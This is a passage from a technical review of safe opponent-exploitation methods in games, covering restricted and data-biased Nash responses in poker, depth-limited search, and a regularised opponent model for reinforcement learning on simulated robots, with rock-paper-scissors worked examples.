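$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\text{gain}(\sigma,\hat\tau).$$

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* that this holds for the 2007 method, though its inventors did not state it. At $p=0.5$, the agent risks no more than it expects to gain, but at $p=0.9$ it may risk up to nine times its expected gain. The expected gain is measured against the model, so if the model is wrong, the agent may take the risk and gain nothing.

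The argument requires a two-player zero-sum game. Ganzfried extends the idea to other games by assuming each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise maximises its own payoff. But in these games, the opponent's best option may not be the worst one for the ego-agent, so the result no longer limits the ego-agent's worst-case loss.

### Rock-paper-scissors for every value of p

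Against the earlier rock-heavy opponent, paper earns 0.25 a round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. If the ego-agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$, its gain is $(x_P-x_S)/4$. Its exploitability is the largest of three losses: $x_P-x_R$ to an opponent who always plays scissors, $x_R-x_S$ to one who always plays paper, and $x_S-x_P$ to one who always plays rock.

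Starting from uniform play, the agent should play more paper and take the probability from scissors first, because scissors loses to the model, while rock protects the agent against an opponent who switches to scissors. Each 0.01 of probability moved from scissors to paper adds 0.005 to the gain and 0.01 to the exploitability, a ratio of gain to exploitability of 1/2. Once scissors runs out, any further probability must come from rock. Each 0.01 then adds only 0.0025 to the gain and 0.02 to the exploitability, a ratio of 1/8.

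The agent makes the first move when 1/2 exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which happens above $p=2/3$. It makes the second when 1/8 does, which happens above $p=8/9$. This gives the full solution:

| Pin probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

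The agent could also gain 1/6 by plain mixing, playing paper two thirds of the time and choosing uniformly at random otherwise. But its exploitability would then be 2/3, twice that of the restricted response. This mixture plays rock 1/9 of the time, paper 7/9 and scissors 1/9. The difference between paper and scissors is 2/3, as in the restricted response, so the gain is the same. However, the mixture reduces rock as much as scissors, so an opponent who switches to scissors wins 7/9 of the time and loses only 1/9.

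The restricted response also ignores small flaws that a best response would exploit. Against the earlier opponent who plays rock 34% of the time, the first rate of exchange is only 0.02, so the restricted response stays uniform unless $p$ is above about 0.98.

Exploitability doesn't change smoothly with $p$. In the rock-heavy example, raising $p$ from 0.66 to 0.67 increases exploitability from 0 to 1/3. The strategies in between are optimal only at exactly $p=2/3$, where they all tie. One of them plays rock 1/3 of the time, paper 8/15 and scissors 2/15. It gains 0.1 at an exploitability of 0.2, twice the gain from plain mixing at the same exploitability. An agent with a fixed limit on its exploitability therefore has to search for a suitable $p$, and a 2026 method does this during play by measuring each candidate's exploitability first.

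### What the restricted responses won

For the poker tests, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ separately for each of the seven targets so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 mb/h. The table gives full-game winnings in mb/h. The "worst other result" columns show each response's lowest winnings against any of the other seven programs.

| Target | Best response v. target | Best response, worst other result | Restricted response v. target | Restricted response, worst other result | CFR5 v. target |
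|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 | 17 |

The restricted responses all won more from their targets than the equilibrium strategy did, and none lost more than 45 mb/h to any opponent. Against the very weak A60 and A80, staying within the limit meant winning less than 30% as much as the best response. Against the three S programs, the restricted responses won almost as much as the best response. The one for S1239 won slightly more, which is possible because the best response was optimal only against the model in the simplified game. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 mb/h from S1239, just 6 less than the restricted response to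 S1239 did, apparently because it exploited weaknesses that the two programs share.

The responses aimed at A60 and A80 each won less than CFR5 against every program except the one they targeted, so an agent that used either against the wrong opponent would have done better to play the equilibrium strategy. The limit of 100 mb/h applies only within the simplified game. An opponent that distinguished between hands the simplification merges might win more.

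Johanson and colleagues then tested the responses against unseen opponents. They gave an adaptive player four counter-strategies, aimed at PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and it used a standard bandit algorithm to find which earned the most in each 1,000-hand match. They compared a player using best responses with one using restricted responses. Against the four known targets, both won more on average than CFR5 did, but the advantage of the player with best responses came entirely from its winnings against A80. Against Bluffbot and Monash, two programs built by other teams for a 2006 competition, the player with restricted responses won more than CFR5 did, while the player with best responses did poorly. Two opponents are a small sample, but this directly tests what an adapting agent needs, since it will rarely have a model of the exact program it meets.

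### When the model rests on few observations

Five million hands is a lot of evidence about an opponent, and Johanson and Bowling (2009) examined what happens with less in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. The opponent to exploit was a program similar to Orange, an overly aggressive player from the First Man-Machine Poker Championship. A perfect counter-strategy in the simplified game would win 28 millibets a game from it. They usually modelled the program from a million games it played against Probe, a player that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability.

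Even with a million games of data, restricted responses with a high $p$ did well against the model but markedly worse against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. A model built from a million games of the program playing itself was useless for this purpose. A program playing itself never enters large parts of the game, and there the model used its default of always calling. The response was therefore designed to exploit a habit that the real opponent didn't have.

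The trouble is that a single $p$ expresses the same confidence in the model everywhere. An agent may have thousands of observations of the first decision in a hand and none of some decisions near the end. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response sets the probability separately at each information set $I$, according to the number of times $n_I$ that the agent has seen the opponent act there. The opponent in the modified game plays

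$$\tau(a\mid I)=P_{\text{conf}}(I)\,\hat\tau(a\mid I)+\bigl(1-P_{\text{conf}}(I)\bigr)\,\tau'(a\mid I),$$

where $\tau'$ is free. So the opponent can depart from the model at any decision, whereas in the 2007 version the chance move settles the matter once for the whole hand. Where the agent has no observations, $P_{\text{conf}}$ is 0. The response then prepares for the worst at that point, and the model needs no default action.

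They tried four rules for turning observations into confidence. Each also has a ceiling, $P_{\max}$, which does the job that $p$ did before. With the ceiling at 1, the rules give these values:

| Observations at the information set | 1-Step | 10-Step | 0–10 Linear | 1-Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
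| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The 1-Step rule removes the default action but treats a single observation as fully reliable, and its responses still overfitted. This shows that poor frequency estimates can cause overfitting even without the default action. The other three rules did not overfit, even with the ceiling at 1. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the 0–10 Linear responses gained very little, but they also became only marginally more exploitable if the ceiling was below 1. They could also use self-play data, though games against Probe remained better.

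The curve has a Bayesian justification. Its general form is $P_{\max}\,n_I/(s+n_I)$, with $s=1$ in the table. A Bayesian whose prior belief is worth $s$ imaginary observations gives $n_I$ real observations a weight of $n_I/(s+n_I)$. Johanson and Bowling prove that, when $P_{\max}=1$, the data-biased response maximises the agent's payoff under the least favourable prior of strength up to $s$ from a standard family, the Dirichlet distributions. The free part of the opponent's strategy represents whatever the agent might have wrongly assumed before it had data.

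These results come from one target program. Each observation included both players' private cards, but a real poker player does not see the opponent's cards when someone folds. Estimating a model from partly hidden hands is harder, and the paper does not address it.

### Games too large to solve whole

Both methods solve a complete game in advance, even if it is a simplified one. Strong programs for bigger games use depth-limited solving instead. At each move, they search a few moves ahead and use a value function, usually a neural network, to estimate the outcome from there if both sides played an equilibrium. In 2021, Milec and colleagues combined this with the restricted Nash response by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ within the searched part of the game and using the value function for the rest.

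Restarting a search in the middle of a game with hidden information is hard because the free opponent might have reached this point by another route. Solvers therefore add a small artificial game, called a gadget, at the start of each search to represent the opponent's earlier options. The usual gadgets work for an agent that is trying to stay at equilibrium, but they can give a wrong estimate of how much the agent loses by departing from it. In one small example, the true loss is 3. One common gadget gives 3.5, which would make the agent too cautious, and another gives 2, which would make it more exploitable than intended.

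Milec and colleagues' remedy is the full gadget, which keeps all previously searched parts of the game in each new search. The searches therefore grow as the game goes on, which is manageable in poker but not in long games such as Stratego. With the full gadget, exploitability is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the gain, as before, plus terms for errors in the value function and the solver. With the faster gadgets, the method has no such guarantee.

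The experiments tested the method in Leduc hold'em against random strategies and against partly trained ones, produced by stopping an equilibrium solver early. At $p=0.5$, the bound allows exploitability as high as the gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of that. The method could gain more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy that earns most against the given opponent, while its exploitability stayed close to zero. With an imperfect value function, however, exploitability could exceed the gain against opponents that were already close to optimal, because there was little to win and the value function's errors still added to the exploitability.

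Their best-known result comes from no-limit hold'em, where their search won 1,774 ± 137 thousandths of a big blind per hand from SlumBot, a standard benchmark program. Two earlier methods won 1,388 ± 150 and 1,259. But their search used $p=1$, a best response with no protection, and SlumBot's author had given them its strategy. The result shows that the search can exploit a known opponent in a very large game, but not how safely it can do so.

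Another limitation is that the value function assumes sensible play beyond the search depth, so the agent can't plan to exploit mistakes that the opponent will make later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) show this in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so the agent should hide its ship there. The 2021 method, again with $p=1$, got the game value of 0.25 when it looked one or two opposing moves ahead, and won every game only when it looked three ahead.

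The new method replaces the value function with a small portfolio of complete strategies. When the search reaches its limit, each player picks one strategy from its portfolio for the rest of the game. The exception is the copy where the opponent follows the model, in which the opponent keeps following it to the end. The program estimates the resulting payoffs by playing out sample games. In the small Battleships game, the method won every time at every depth.

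In Leduc hold'em at $p=1$, the new method won much more than the old one against two opponents designed to make their mistakes late. The first opponent checks or folds at every turn before the public card appears, and bets or calls at every turn afterwards. The new method won 2.3 chips a game from it, compared with 1 for the old method. Against a variant that folds to bets in the second round, the new method won 4.2 chips a game, compared with 1. The difference was much smaller against 1,000 random opponents, 2.536 compared with 2.475.

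Safety now depends on the portfolio. The method gives an exact restricted Nash response if the portfolios contain every deterministic strategy worth considering, but a five-by-five Battleships board with two ships would require about $10^{25}$ strategies. In the Leduc tests, the agent's portfolio had two strategies, one that only checks and folds and one that bets and calls. The resulting strategies were mostly closer to the ideal trade-off than those of the 2021 method. However, the agent could no longer find an unexploitable strategy at any value of $p$, so lowering $p$ to zero did not return it to equilibrium.

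## A regularised opponent model for deep reinforcement learning: the method

The poker methods all depend on a solver that can work through the game, or at least the next part of it. In robot control, the tree of possible games is too large to write out and solve, because the actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on each joint, and a single match can involve hundreds of decisions. Shen and How designed their 2022 method for this setting. It fits an opponent model to a small record of the opponent's play, while keeping the model close to a set of robust opponents from earlier training. The ego-agent then trains against the model by reinforcement learning.

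Shen and How argue that holding the opponent model close to robust play keeps the ego-agent hard to exploit. A rock-paper-scissors example shows that this is not enough by itself, though other parts of their method may help.

### Three opponents they rejected

The ego-agent learns whatever works against its training opponent, so the choice of opponent matters a great deal. Shen and How consider three candidates.

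One option is to train the ego-agent against the real opponent. However, a competitor is unlikely to share its policy, and even if it did, the ego-agent would learn a best response that another opponent could exploit.

Another approach is to learn a model purely from the opponent's observed play, which doesn't require the opponent's cooperation. An early neural example is *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a network learns a policy and a representation of the opponent's behaviour together. In robotics, an agent that can see the positions and velocities of both bodies can usually work out what the opponent observed and did. But a best response to the model is as brittle as a best response to the real opponent, and the model may also be wrong.

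The last candidate is an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy. Shen and How reject it because the ego-agent would then ignore the weaknesses of its actual opponent. They do say that training against it produces the least exploitable policy, since the ego-agent's optimal reply to an equilibrium opponent is also an equilibrium strategy. However, an equilibrium strategy is only one of the optimal replies, so this training need not produce a robust agent.

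### An equilibrium prior

Shen and How combine the last two candidates using Bayes' rule, which says how to update a belief when new evidence arrives. Let $\Pi$ be the distribution from which the opponent draws its policies, and let $\mathcal D$ be the record of its play. Then

$$p(\Pi\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p^{\text{NE}}(\Pi)\;p(\mathcal D\mid\Pi).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the agent's belief before it has seen any play, which is based on the Nash equilibrium. The second is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate $\Pi$ explains the recorded actions. Their product gives the posterior, the updated belief. With no data, the posterior equals the prior, and as data accumulates, the likelihood increasingly outweighs the prior.

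They justify the prior by saying that an agent with no information does best to minimise its exploitability. This is a good reason for the ego-agent to play an equilibrium strategy, but it isn't evidence that opponents play one.

The formula also doesn't specify how the prior represents the equilibrium, and this choice strongly affects how the agent learns. Suppose the agent believes that its rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays the same throw, and that this throw is equally likely to be any of the three. After seeing a single rock, the agent will be certain that the opponent always plays rock. If the agent instead starts out certain that the opponent plays uniformly at random, no amount of data will change that belief.

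The prior has to cover a range of strategies around the equilibrium for the belief to shift gradually. Poker researchers often use a Dirichlet distribution, which is equivalent to having already observed the opponent take some actions. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes the standard procedure for simple games. The agent starts with a count for each action, adds one whenever it sees that action, and best responds to an opponent who plays each action with probability proportional to its count.

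Versions of this idea for larger games predate the robot work. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm combined a precomputed equilibrium strategy with the opponent's observed action frequencies and played a best response to the result. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) gives an approximate equilibrium as much weight as five hands of poker, a value chosen because it performed well in tests, but relies on a separate worst-case analysis for safety. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still lists a Dirichlet prior centred on an equilibrium among its options.

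### Two approximations

For a simulated robot, neither the equilibrium nor the posterior is practical to compute. Shen and How therefore replace the equilibrium with a policy ensemble and the posterior with its single most probable policy.

The ensemble comes from a simple training procedure:

1. Create $N$ ego-agent policies and $N$ opponent policies at random.
2. Pick one policy from each side at random and let them play an episode.
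3. Update both policies to earn more reward.
4. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of iterations.

Each policy has to cope with several opponents, so it is less able to specialise against one. Shen and How cite earlier studies in which ensembles were much less exploitable than policies trained without one. An ensemble is not necessarily an equilibrium, however, because each policy learns to do well on average against the current members of the other side, whereas an equilibrium strategy has to do well against the worst possible opponent. Two ensembles that train only with each other could still share a weakness that training never exposes.

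Shen (2019) had already used ensembles in a different problem. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* sets up a game in which an officer must decide whether an approaching figure is an ally or an enemy. The officer gains 10 for tagging an enemy and loses 20 for tagging an ally. It can give up some reward for a check that is right 80% of the time, or judge from how the figure moves, but an enemy may head towards the allies' base to mislead it. Shen trained an ensemble of opponents for each type and averaged each ensemble into one representative policy. The officer used these policies to update its belief about the figure's type by Bayes' rule.

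That work also gives evidence that ensembles reduce overfitting. Shen trained officers against single opponents and against an ensemble of four, which ranged from short-sighted to far-sighted. He then froze each officer and trained a new opponent against it. Officers trained against a single opponent generally earned more in training, but the officer trained against the ensemble did best against its new opponent. In another comparison, the officer trained with the full method averaged −13.2 in training and −14.4 in evaluation, while one trained without the method's techniques for diversifying and selecting the ensemble averaged −11.8 and −16.5.

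A later version of this work, *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2021), reported that the resulting policy also did well against unseen opponents. In both versions, the agent updates its belief about the opponent's type during play but does not retrain its policy. The 2022 method adds that retraining. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Scenarios* (2022), presents the two methods as successive stages, with robust training in advance followed by safe adaptation to new opponents.

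Ensembles take a lot of computation to train because every policy has to train against several others. Shen and How reduce this computation in *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by representing an ensemble within one network.

The other approximation, a single best estimate, discards the agent's uncertainty about the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* states that such an estimate is very unlikely to match the opponent's strategy exactly, and that an agent relying on it could do poorly.

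### The three terms of the loss

The opponent model $\hat\tau$ is a neural network that gives a probability distribution over the opponent's actions $a$ for each observation $o$. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathbb D(\text{ensemble},\tau)\;-\;\lambda_1\sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal D}\log\tau(a\mid o)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\mathbb E\left[R_{\text{opp}}\right],$$

where $R_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's total reward and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the second and third terms relative to the first.

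**Closeness to the ensemble.** The first term corresponds to the prior. There are several standard formulas for the distance between two policies, but Shen and How saw no clear basis for choosing one, so they train a network to measure it. This network, the discriminator, receives an observation and an action and estimates the probability $D(o,a)$ that the pair came from the ensemble rather than the model. It learns by minimising

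$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{ensemble}}\left[\log D(o,a)\right]-\mathbb E_{\tau}\left[\log\left(1-D(o,a)\right)\right].$$

The opponent model's penalty is then $-\mathbb E_\tau[\log D(o,a)]$, which is high when the discriminator easily distinguishes the model's actions from the ensemble's. This technique comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a program is trained to imitate an expert by producing actions that a discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's.

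In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the ensemble plays uniformly and the model plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. An ideal discriminator compares how often the ensemble and the model make each throw. It gives rock a probability of $0.333/(0.333+0.8)=0.29$ of coming from the ensemble, and paper and scissors 0.77 each. The model's penalty is 1.03. If the model reduces rock to 45% and splits the rest equally, the penalty drops to 0.72. The minimum is 0.69 ($\ln 2$), which the model reaches when it plays identically to the ensemble and the discriminator can't tell them apart.

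The discriminator needs only samples of play, so it works with continuous actions and with an ensemble that has no simple formula. But a single model may not be able to imitate a varied ensemble well. If some members dodge left and others dodge right, a policy with a single peak over movements has to favour one side or move somewhere in between.

**Imitation of recorded play.** The second term, which corresponds to the likelihood, is the negative log-likelihood of the opponent's recorded actions. It falls as the model gives those actions higher probability. Learning from recorded actions like this is called behaviour cloning.

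The record contains no data on situations the opponent never entered. The 2007 poker models assumed that the opponent would always call in those situations. This method's ensemble term instead pushes the model towards the behaviour of a competent opponent, which is a more sensible default.

The balance between data and prior is less principled. In the Bayesian formula, 10,000 recorded actions count for far more against the prior than 10 do. If the program averages the imitation term over small batches of data, as is common, the term's weight depends only on $\lambda_1$, not on the amount of data. A researcher would then have to raise $\lambda_1$ by hand as the data grows to reproduce the Bayesian behaviour.

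**Reinforcement learning against the ego-agent.** The third term trains the model to maximise its reward against the ego-agent's current policies. Since the game is zero-sum, this also means minimising the ego-agent's reward. The term has no counterpart in the Bayesian formula. Shen and How added it because they found it could matter a lot against an opponent that keeps changing, though it made little difference against a fixed one. It gives the model some of the freedom that the restricted Nash response gives its opponent, but here a single policy has to both imitate the record and minimise the ego-agent's reward.

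The paper's formulas would not work as intended if implemented as printed. The paper minimises the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, which would make those actions as unlikely as possible, and its discriminator loss has no finite minimum. The versions above use the standard signs, which fit the paper's descriptions of both terms.

### The adaptation loop

Adaptation starts with the two trained ensembles and the record $\mathcal D$ of play between the ego-agent and its new opponent. It then goes as follows:

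1. Freeze the opponent ensemble, which serves as the reference from now on.
2. Start the opponent model as a random policy, and start the ego-agent from its trained ensemble.
3. Take one gradient step to reduce the opponent model's loss.
4. Take one gradient step to raise the average reward of the ego-agent's ensemble against the updated model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then return the adapted ego-agent ensemble.

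The ego-agent uses the real opponent only to collect the record, then does all its training against the model. This reduces the number of real matches needed, but a physical robot would need a good simulator of both bodies for the training.

Because the opponent model starts as a random policy, the ego-agent's first updates are against an opponent that resembles neither the real one nor the ensemble. These updates may weaken a policy that was initially robust. The model could instead start as a copy of an ensemble member.

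### An earlier regularised model built for cooperation

Regularised opponent models already existed in deep reinforcement learning, but for a different purpose. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, wanted agents to coordinate in cooperative games, and used "opponent" for any other agent, including a partner. Leaving out discounting, an agent in their method chooses its policy $\pi$ and its model $\rho$ of the partner to maximise the sum over time of

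$$\mathbb E\left[R(s,a,b)\right]+\alpha H(\pi)-\text{KL}\left(\rho\,\|\,P\right).$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action and $b$ the partner's. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the agent's policy is, $\alpha$ is the entropy's weight, and $P$ contains the frequencies of the partner's past actions. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model departs from those frequencies.

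The reward is part of this objective, so the model leans towards actions that would be good for the team, even if the partner rarely plays them. The best model takes the observed frequency of each action and multiplies it by a factor that increases with the reward the action makes possible:

$$\rho^*(b\mid s)\;\propto\;P(b\mid s)\left(\sum_a e^{Q(s,a,b)/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Q$ is the long-run value of the pair of actions.

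Tian and colleagues tested this on the climbing game, in which two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 11 if both choose A, but both lose 30 if one chooses A and the other B. Suppose the partner has played A 10% of the time and C 90%. For a single round with $\alpha=1$, the formula gives a probability of about 92% that the partner will play A. This very optimistic prediction can be useful. In their experiments, the agent's model came to predict A before the partner had settled on it. The agent then chose A, which made A the better choice for the partner, and both players settled on A.

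In a competitive game, the same optimism would be dangerous, because the agent would expect its opponent to make helpful mistakes. Shen and How's reinforcement term instead pushes their model towards actions that hurt the ego-agent. Tian and colleagues regularise their model by holding it near observed play, which keeps its optimism realistic, while Shen and How use a robust ensemble to keep theirs from overfitting to a small amount of observed play. Tian and colleagues showed convergence to the best joint outcome only in experiments where every agent used their method.

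### Pulling the model towards equilibrium is not enough

Shen and How say that the prior keeps exploitability low by regularising the posterior. A small rock-paper-scissors example tests this claim.

Suppose the agent has seen its opponent play 8 rocks, 1 paper and 1 scissors. To keep its opponent model near equilibrium, the agent adds 30 imaginary observations, 10 of each throw. The counts become 18, 11 and 11, so the estimated probability of rock falls from 80% to 45%, and paper and scissors rise from 10% to 27.5% each.

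The best response is still to play paper every time. The agent now expects to win $0.45-0.275=0.175$ a round instead of 0.7. An opponent who switches to scissors will beat it every round, so its exploitability is 1, as it was without the imaginary observations.

Adding more of them doesn't help, because paper remains the only best response as long as rock looks even slightly too common. Keeping the full posterior wouldn't help in this game either, because the expected payoff depends only on the average of the strategies the agent considers possible. With a Dirichlet prior, that average is the 45% estimate.

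The restricted Nash response gives a different answer with the same weights. Since 10 of the 40 observations are real, suppose the opponent follows the observed frequencies with probability $p=1/4$ and otherwise plays freely. The ego-agent then plays uniformly, with an exploitability of 0, and continues to do so until $p$ exceeds about 0.42. The answers differ because the free opponent punishes the ego-agent for playing too much paper, whereas the imaginary observations stay uniform whatever the ego-agent does.

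### What else could limit exploitability

In Shen and How's method, the reinforcement term can do something similar, because it allows the model to change in response to the ego-agent. A simplified version of their loss shows how. Let the 40 observations stand in for the ensemble and imitation terms, so the model minimises

$$-\left[0.45\log\tau(R)+0.275\log\tau(P)+0.275\log\tau(S)\right]+\lambda_2\,u(\sigma,\tau),$$

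while the ego-agent maximises its payoff $u(\sigma,\tau)$. At $\lambda_2=1$, the two are in balance when the model plays uniformly and the ego-agent plays rock 33.3% of the time, paper 50.8% and scissors 15.8%. The ego-agent can't improve, because every throw earns the same against uniform play. The model can't improve either, since any move back towards rock would fit the observations better but lose exactly as much to the ego-agent's extra paper.

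The ego-agent's exploitability is then only 0.175. Against an opponent who actually plays rock 80% of the time, it would still score 0.245 a round, compared with 0.7 for always playing paper. Doubling $\lambda_2$ halves both the agent's exploitability and its score against this opponent.

This is encouraging, but it assumes that both sides reach the balance point. Neural networks that take alternating gradient steps may circle around it or settle elsewhere. The model also has to find the ego-agent's weaknesses by reinforcement learning and, like any exploiter, can miss some. With one of the two simulated robots Shen and How tested, the ego-agent was about as robust without this term, so the term can't fully explain the robustness.

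The ego-agent's own ensemble may also help. Suppose one policy always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each has an exploitability of 1, but an agent that draws one of them at random for each round has an exploitability of 0. This only works while the policies remain different. During adaptation they all train against the same opponent model, so they could all end up favouring paper. The 2022 objective does not reward them for staying different, and Shen noted in 2019 that ordinary ensemble training can produce nearly identical policies. In a long episode, an opponent with a memory might also work out which policy it is facing.

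Random play may also protect the agent. Shen and How train the ego-agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy. In rock-paper-scissors, with a fixed weight $\alpha$ on the bonus, the agent plays each throw with probability proportional to $e^{u/\alpha}$, where $u$ is the throw's expected payoff. A slight estimated advantage for paper no longer makes the agent play paper every time, and the smaller the advantage, the closer the agent stays to uniform play. The table shows the agent's exploitability for the two opponent models.

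| Ego-agent's response | Model from data alone (80% rock) | Regularised model (45% rock) |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.998 | 0.69 |
| Entropy bonus, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.58 | 0.13 |

With the entropy bonus, pulling the model towards equilibrium reduces exploitability, and the effect is large at $\alpha=0.5$. However, Shen and How use a version of the algorithm that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the policy's randomness near a target. If the estimated advantage shrinks to a quarter, $\alpha$ can shrink to a quarter too, and the agent plays exactly as before. The randomness still offers some protection, but the regularised model then adds none. For a robot, random variation around one movement is also a poor substitute for switching between tactics.

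Finally, the ego-agent starts from robust policies and moves away from them one gradient step at a time, which can delay a move to an exploitable strategy but doesn't prevent it. With plain gradient steps, the agent moves more slowly when the estimated advantage is smaller, so if it stops early, it will be closer to its robust starting point. But many training algorithms rescale their steps, which can cancel this effect, and Shen and How continued adapting until the average rewards were steady.

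## Testing the regularised model on simulated robots

Shen and How tested their method on two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant. On both, the adapted ego-agent improved against the opponent it had studied and stayed fairly hard for a second, newly trained opponent to beat. The results are good evidence for the ensemble term and weaker evidence for the reinforcement learning term. But the experiment was small, and its measure of safety depends on one trained exploiter.

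### Two agents in one body

Shen and How used Multi-agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in a physics simulator where several agents control different parts of one robot. The ego-agent applies torques to some of the joints and earns reward when the robot moves forward. The opponent controls the other joints and earns the negative of that reward, so it tries to hold the robot still or drag it backwards. Both agents see the positions and velocities of the whole body, and each episode lasts 500 steps.

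The test has a training phase (the first two steps below) and an adaptation phase:

1. Train ensembles of five ego-agent policies and five opponent policies for 10,000 episodes. Between these episodes, train a separate opponent, the first exploiter, to beat the ego-agent's ensemble.
2. Freeze both ensembles and train the first exploiter for another 5,000 episodes on the swimmer or 2,000 on the ant.
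3. Freeze the first exploiter and record 10 episodes (5,000 steps) of its play against the ego-agent.
4. Make a copy of the first exploiter, called the second exploiter.
5. Alternate between adapting the ego-agent, using the record, and training the second exploiter to beat the ego-agent as it now plays. Continue until the average rewards are steady.

The first exploiter trains alongside the ensembles so that the ego-agent doesn't get too far ahead for the exploiter to catch up. The ego-agent never learns from their games, so the first exploiter is still an unseen opponent when adaptation starts.

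The first exploiter doesn't change during adaptation, so a fall in its reward means the ego-agent has learned to play better against that opponent. The second exploiter keeps training to exploit the ego-agent's latest policies, so its reward indicates how exploitable the ego-agent has become. Since the two exploiters start identical, any difference between their rewards comes from the second one's extra training.

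The first exploiter is an unusual opponent to adapt to because it has learned specifically to beat the ego-agent, so adapting to it largely means repairing a weakness. In the poker experiments, by contrast, the agent profited from a program's mistakes. Shen and How did not test adaptation to an opponent that simply played badly. The game value is unknown here, so we can't tell from the rewards whether the adapted agent ever earned a positive gain.

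### How the scores work

Shen and How compared their method with two references. In the first, called the oracle, the ego-agent trains directly against the first exploiter, which would rarely be possible with a real competitor. In the second, the ego-agent keeps training against the opponent ensemble without using the record.

They then measured the area under each exploiter's reward curve. Write $A_1(x)$ for the first exploiter's area when the ego-agent trains by method $x$, and $A_2(x)$ for the second exploiter's. A smaller area is better for the ego-agent. The paper doesn't print the formulas for the scores, but the values it assigns to the references imply

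$$\text{adaptation}(x)=\frac{A_1(\text{ensemble})-A_1(x)}{A_1(\text{ensemble})-A_1(\text{oracle})},\qquad \text{robustness}(x)=\frac{A_2(\text{oracle})-A_2(x)}{A_2(\text{oracle})-A_2(\text{ensemble})}.$$

The oracle therefore scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and the ensemble reference scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. The overall score is the sum of the adaptation and robustness scores.

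| Ego-agent trains against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Swimmer: overall | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness | Ant: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exploiter (oracle) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Opponent ensemble | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Complete opponent model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Model without ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | −0.25 | 0.76 | −0.60 | 0.16 |
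| Model without imitation term | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Model without reinforcement term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

A robustness of 1.01 means that the second exploiter did about as well against the agent as against one that had only trained with the ensemble, so the agent could still be exploitable. An adaptation score of 0.50 means that the agent got half the oracle's advantage over the ensemble reference, which could be a large or a small amount of reward. Shen and How describe the complete method as near-optimal in both robustness and adaptation, but by this measure its adaptation is only about halfway between the ensemble reference and the oracle.

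An overall score of 1 is a natural baseline. Suppose that before each episode an agent randomly chooses which policy to play, picking the oracle's with probability $q$ and the ensemble-trained one otherwise. Its adaptation score is $q$. Its worst-case payoff is at least the weighted average of the two policies' worst cases, so with perfect exploiters its robustness would be at least $1-q$ and its overall score at least 1.

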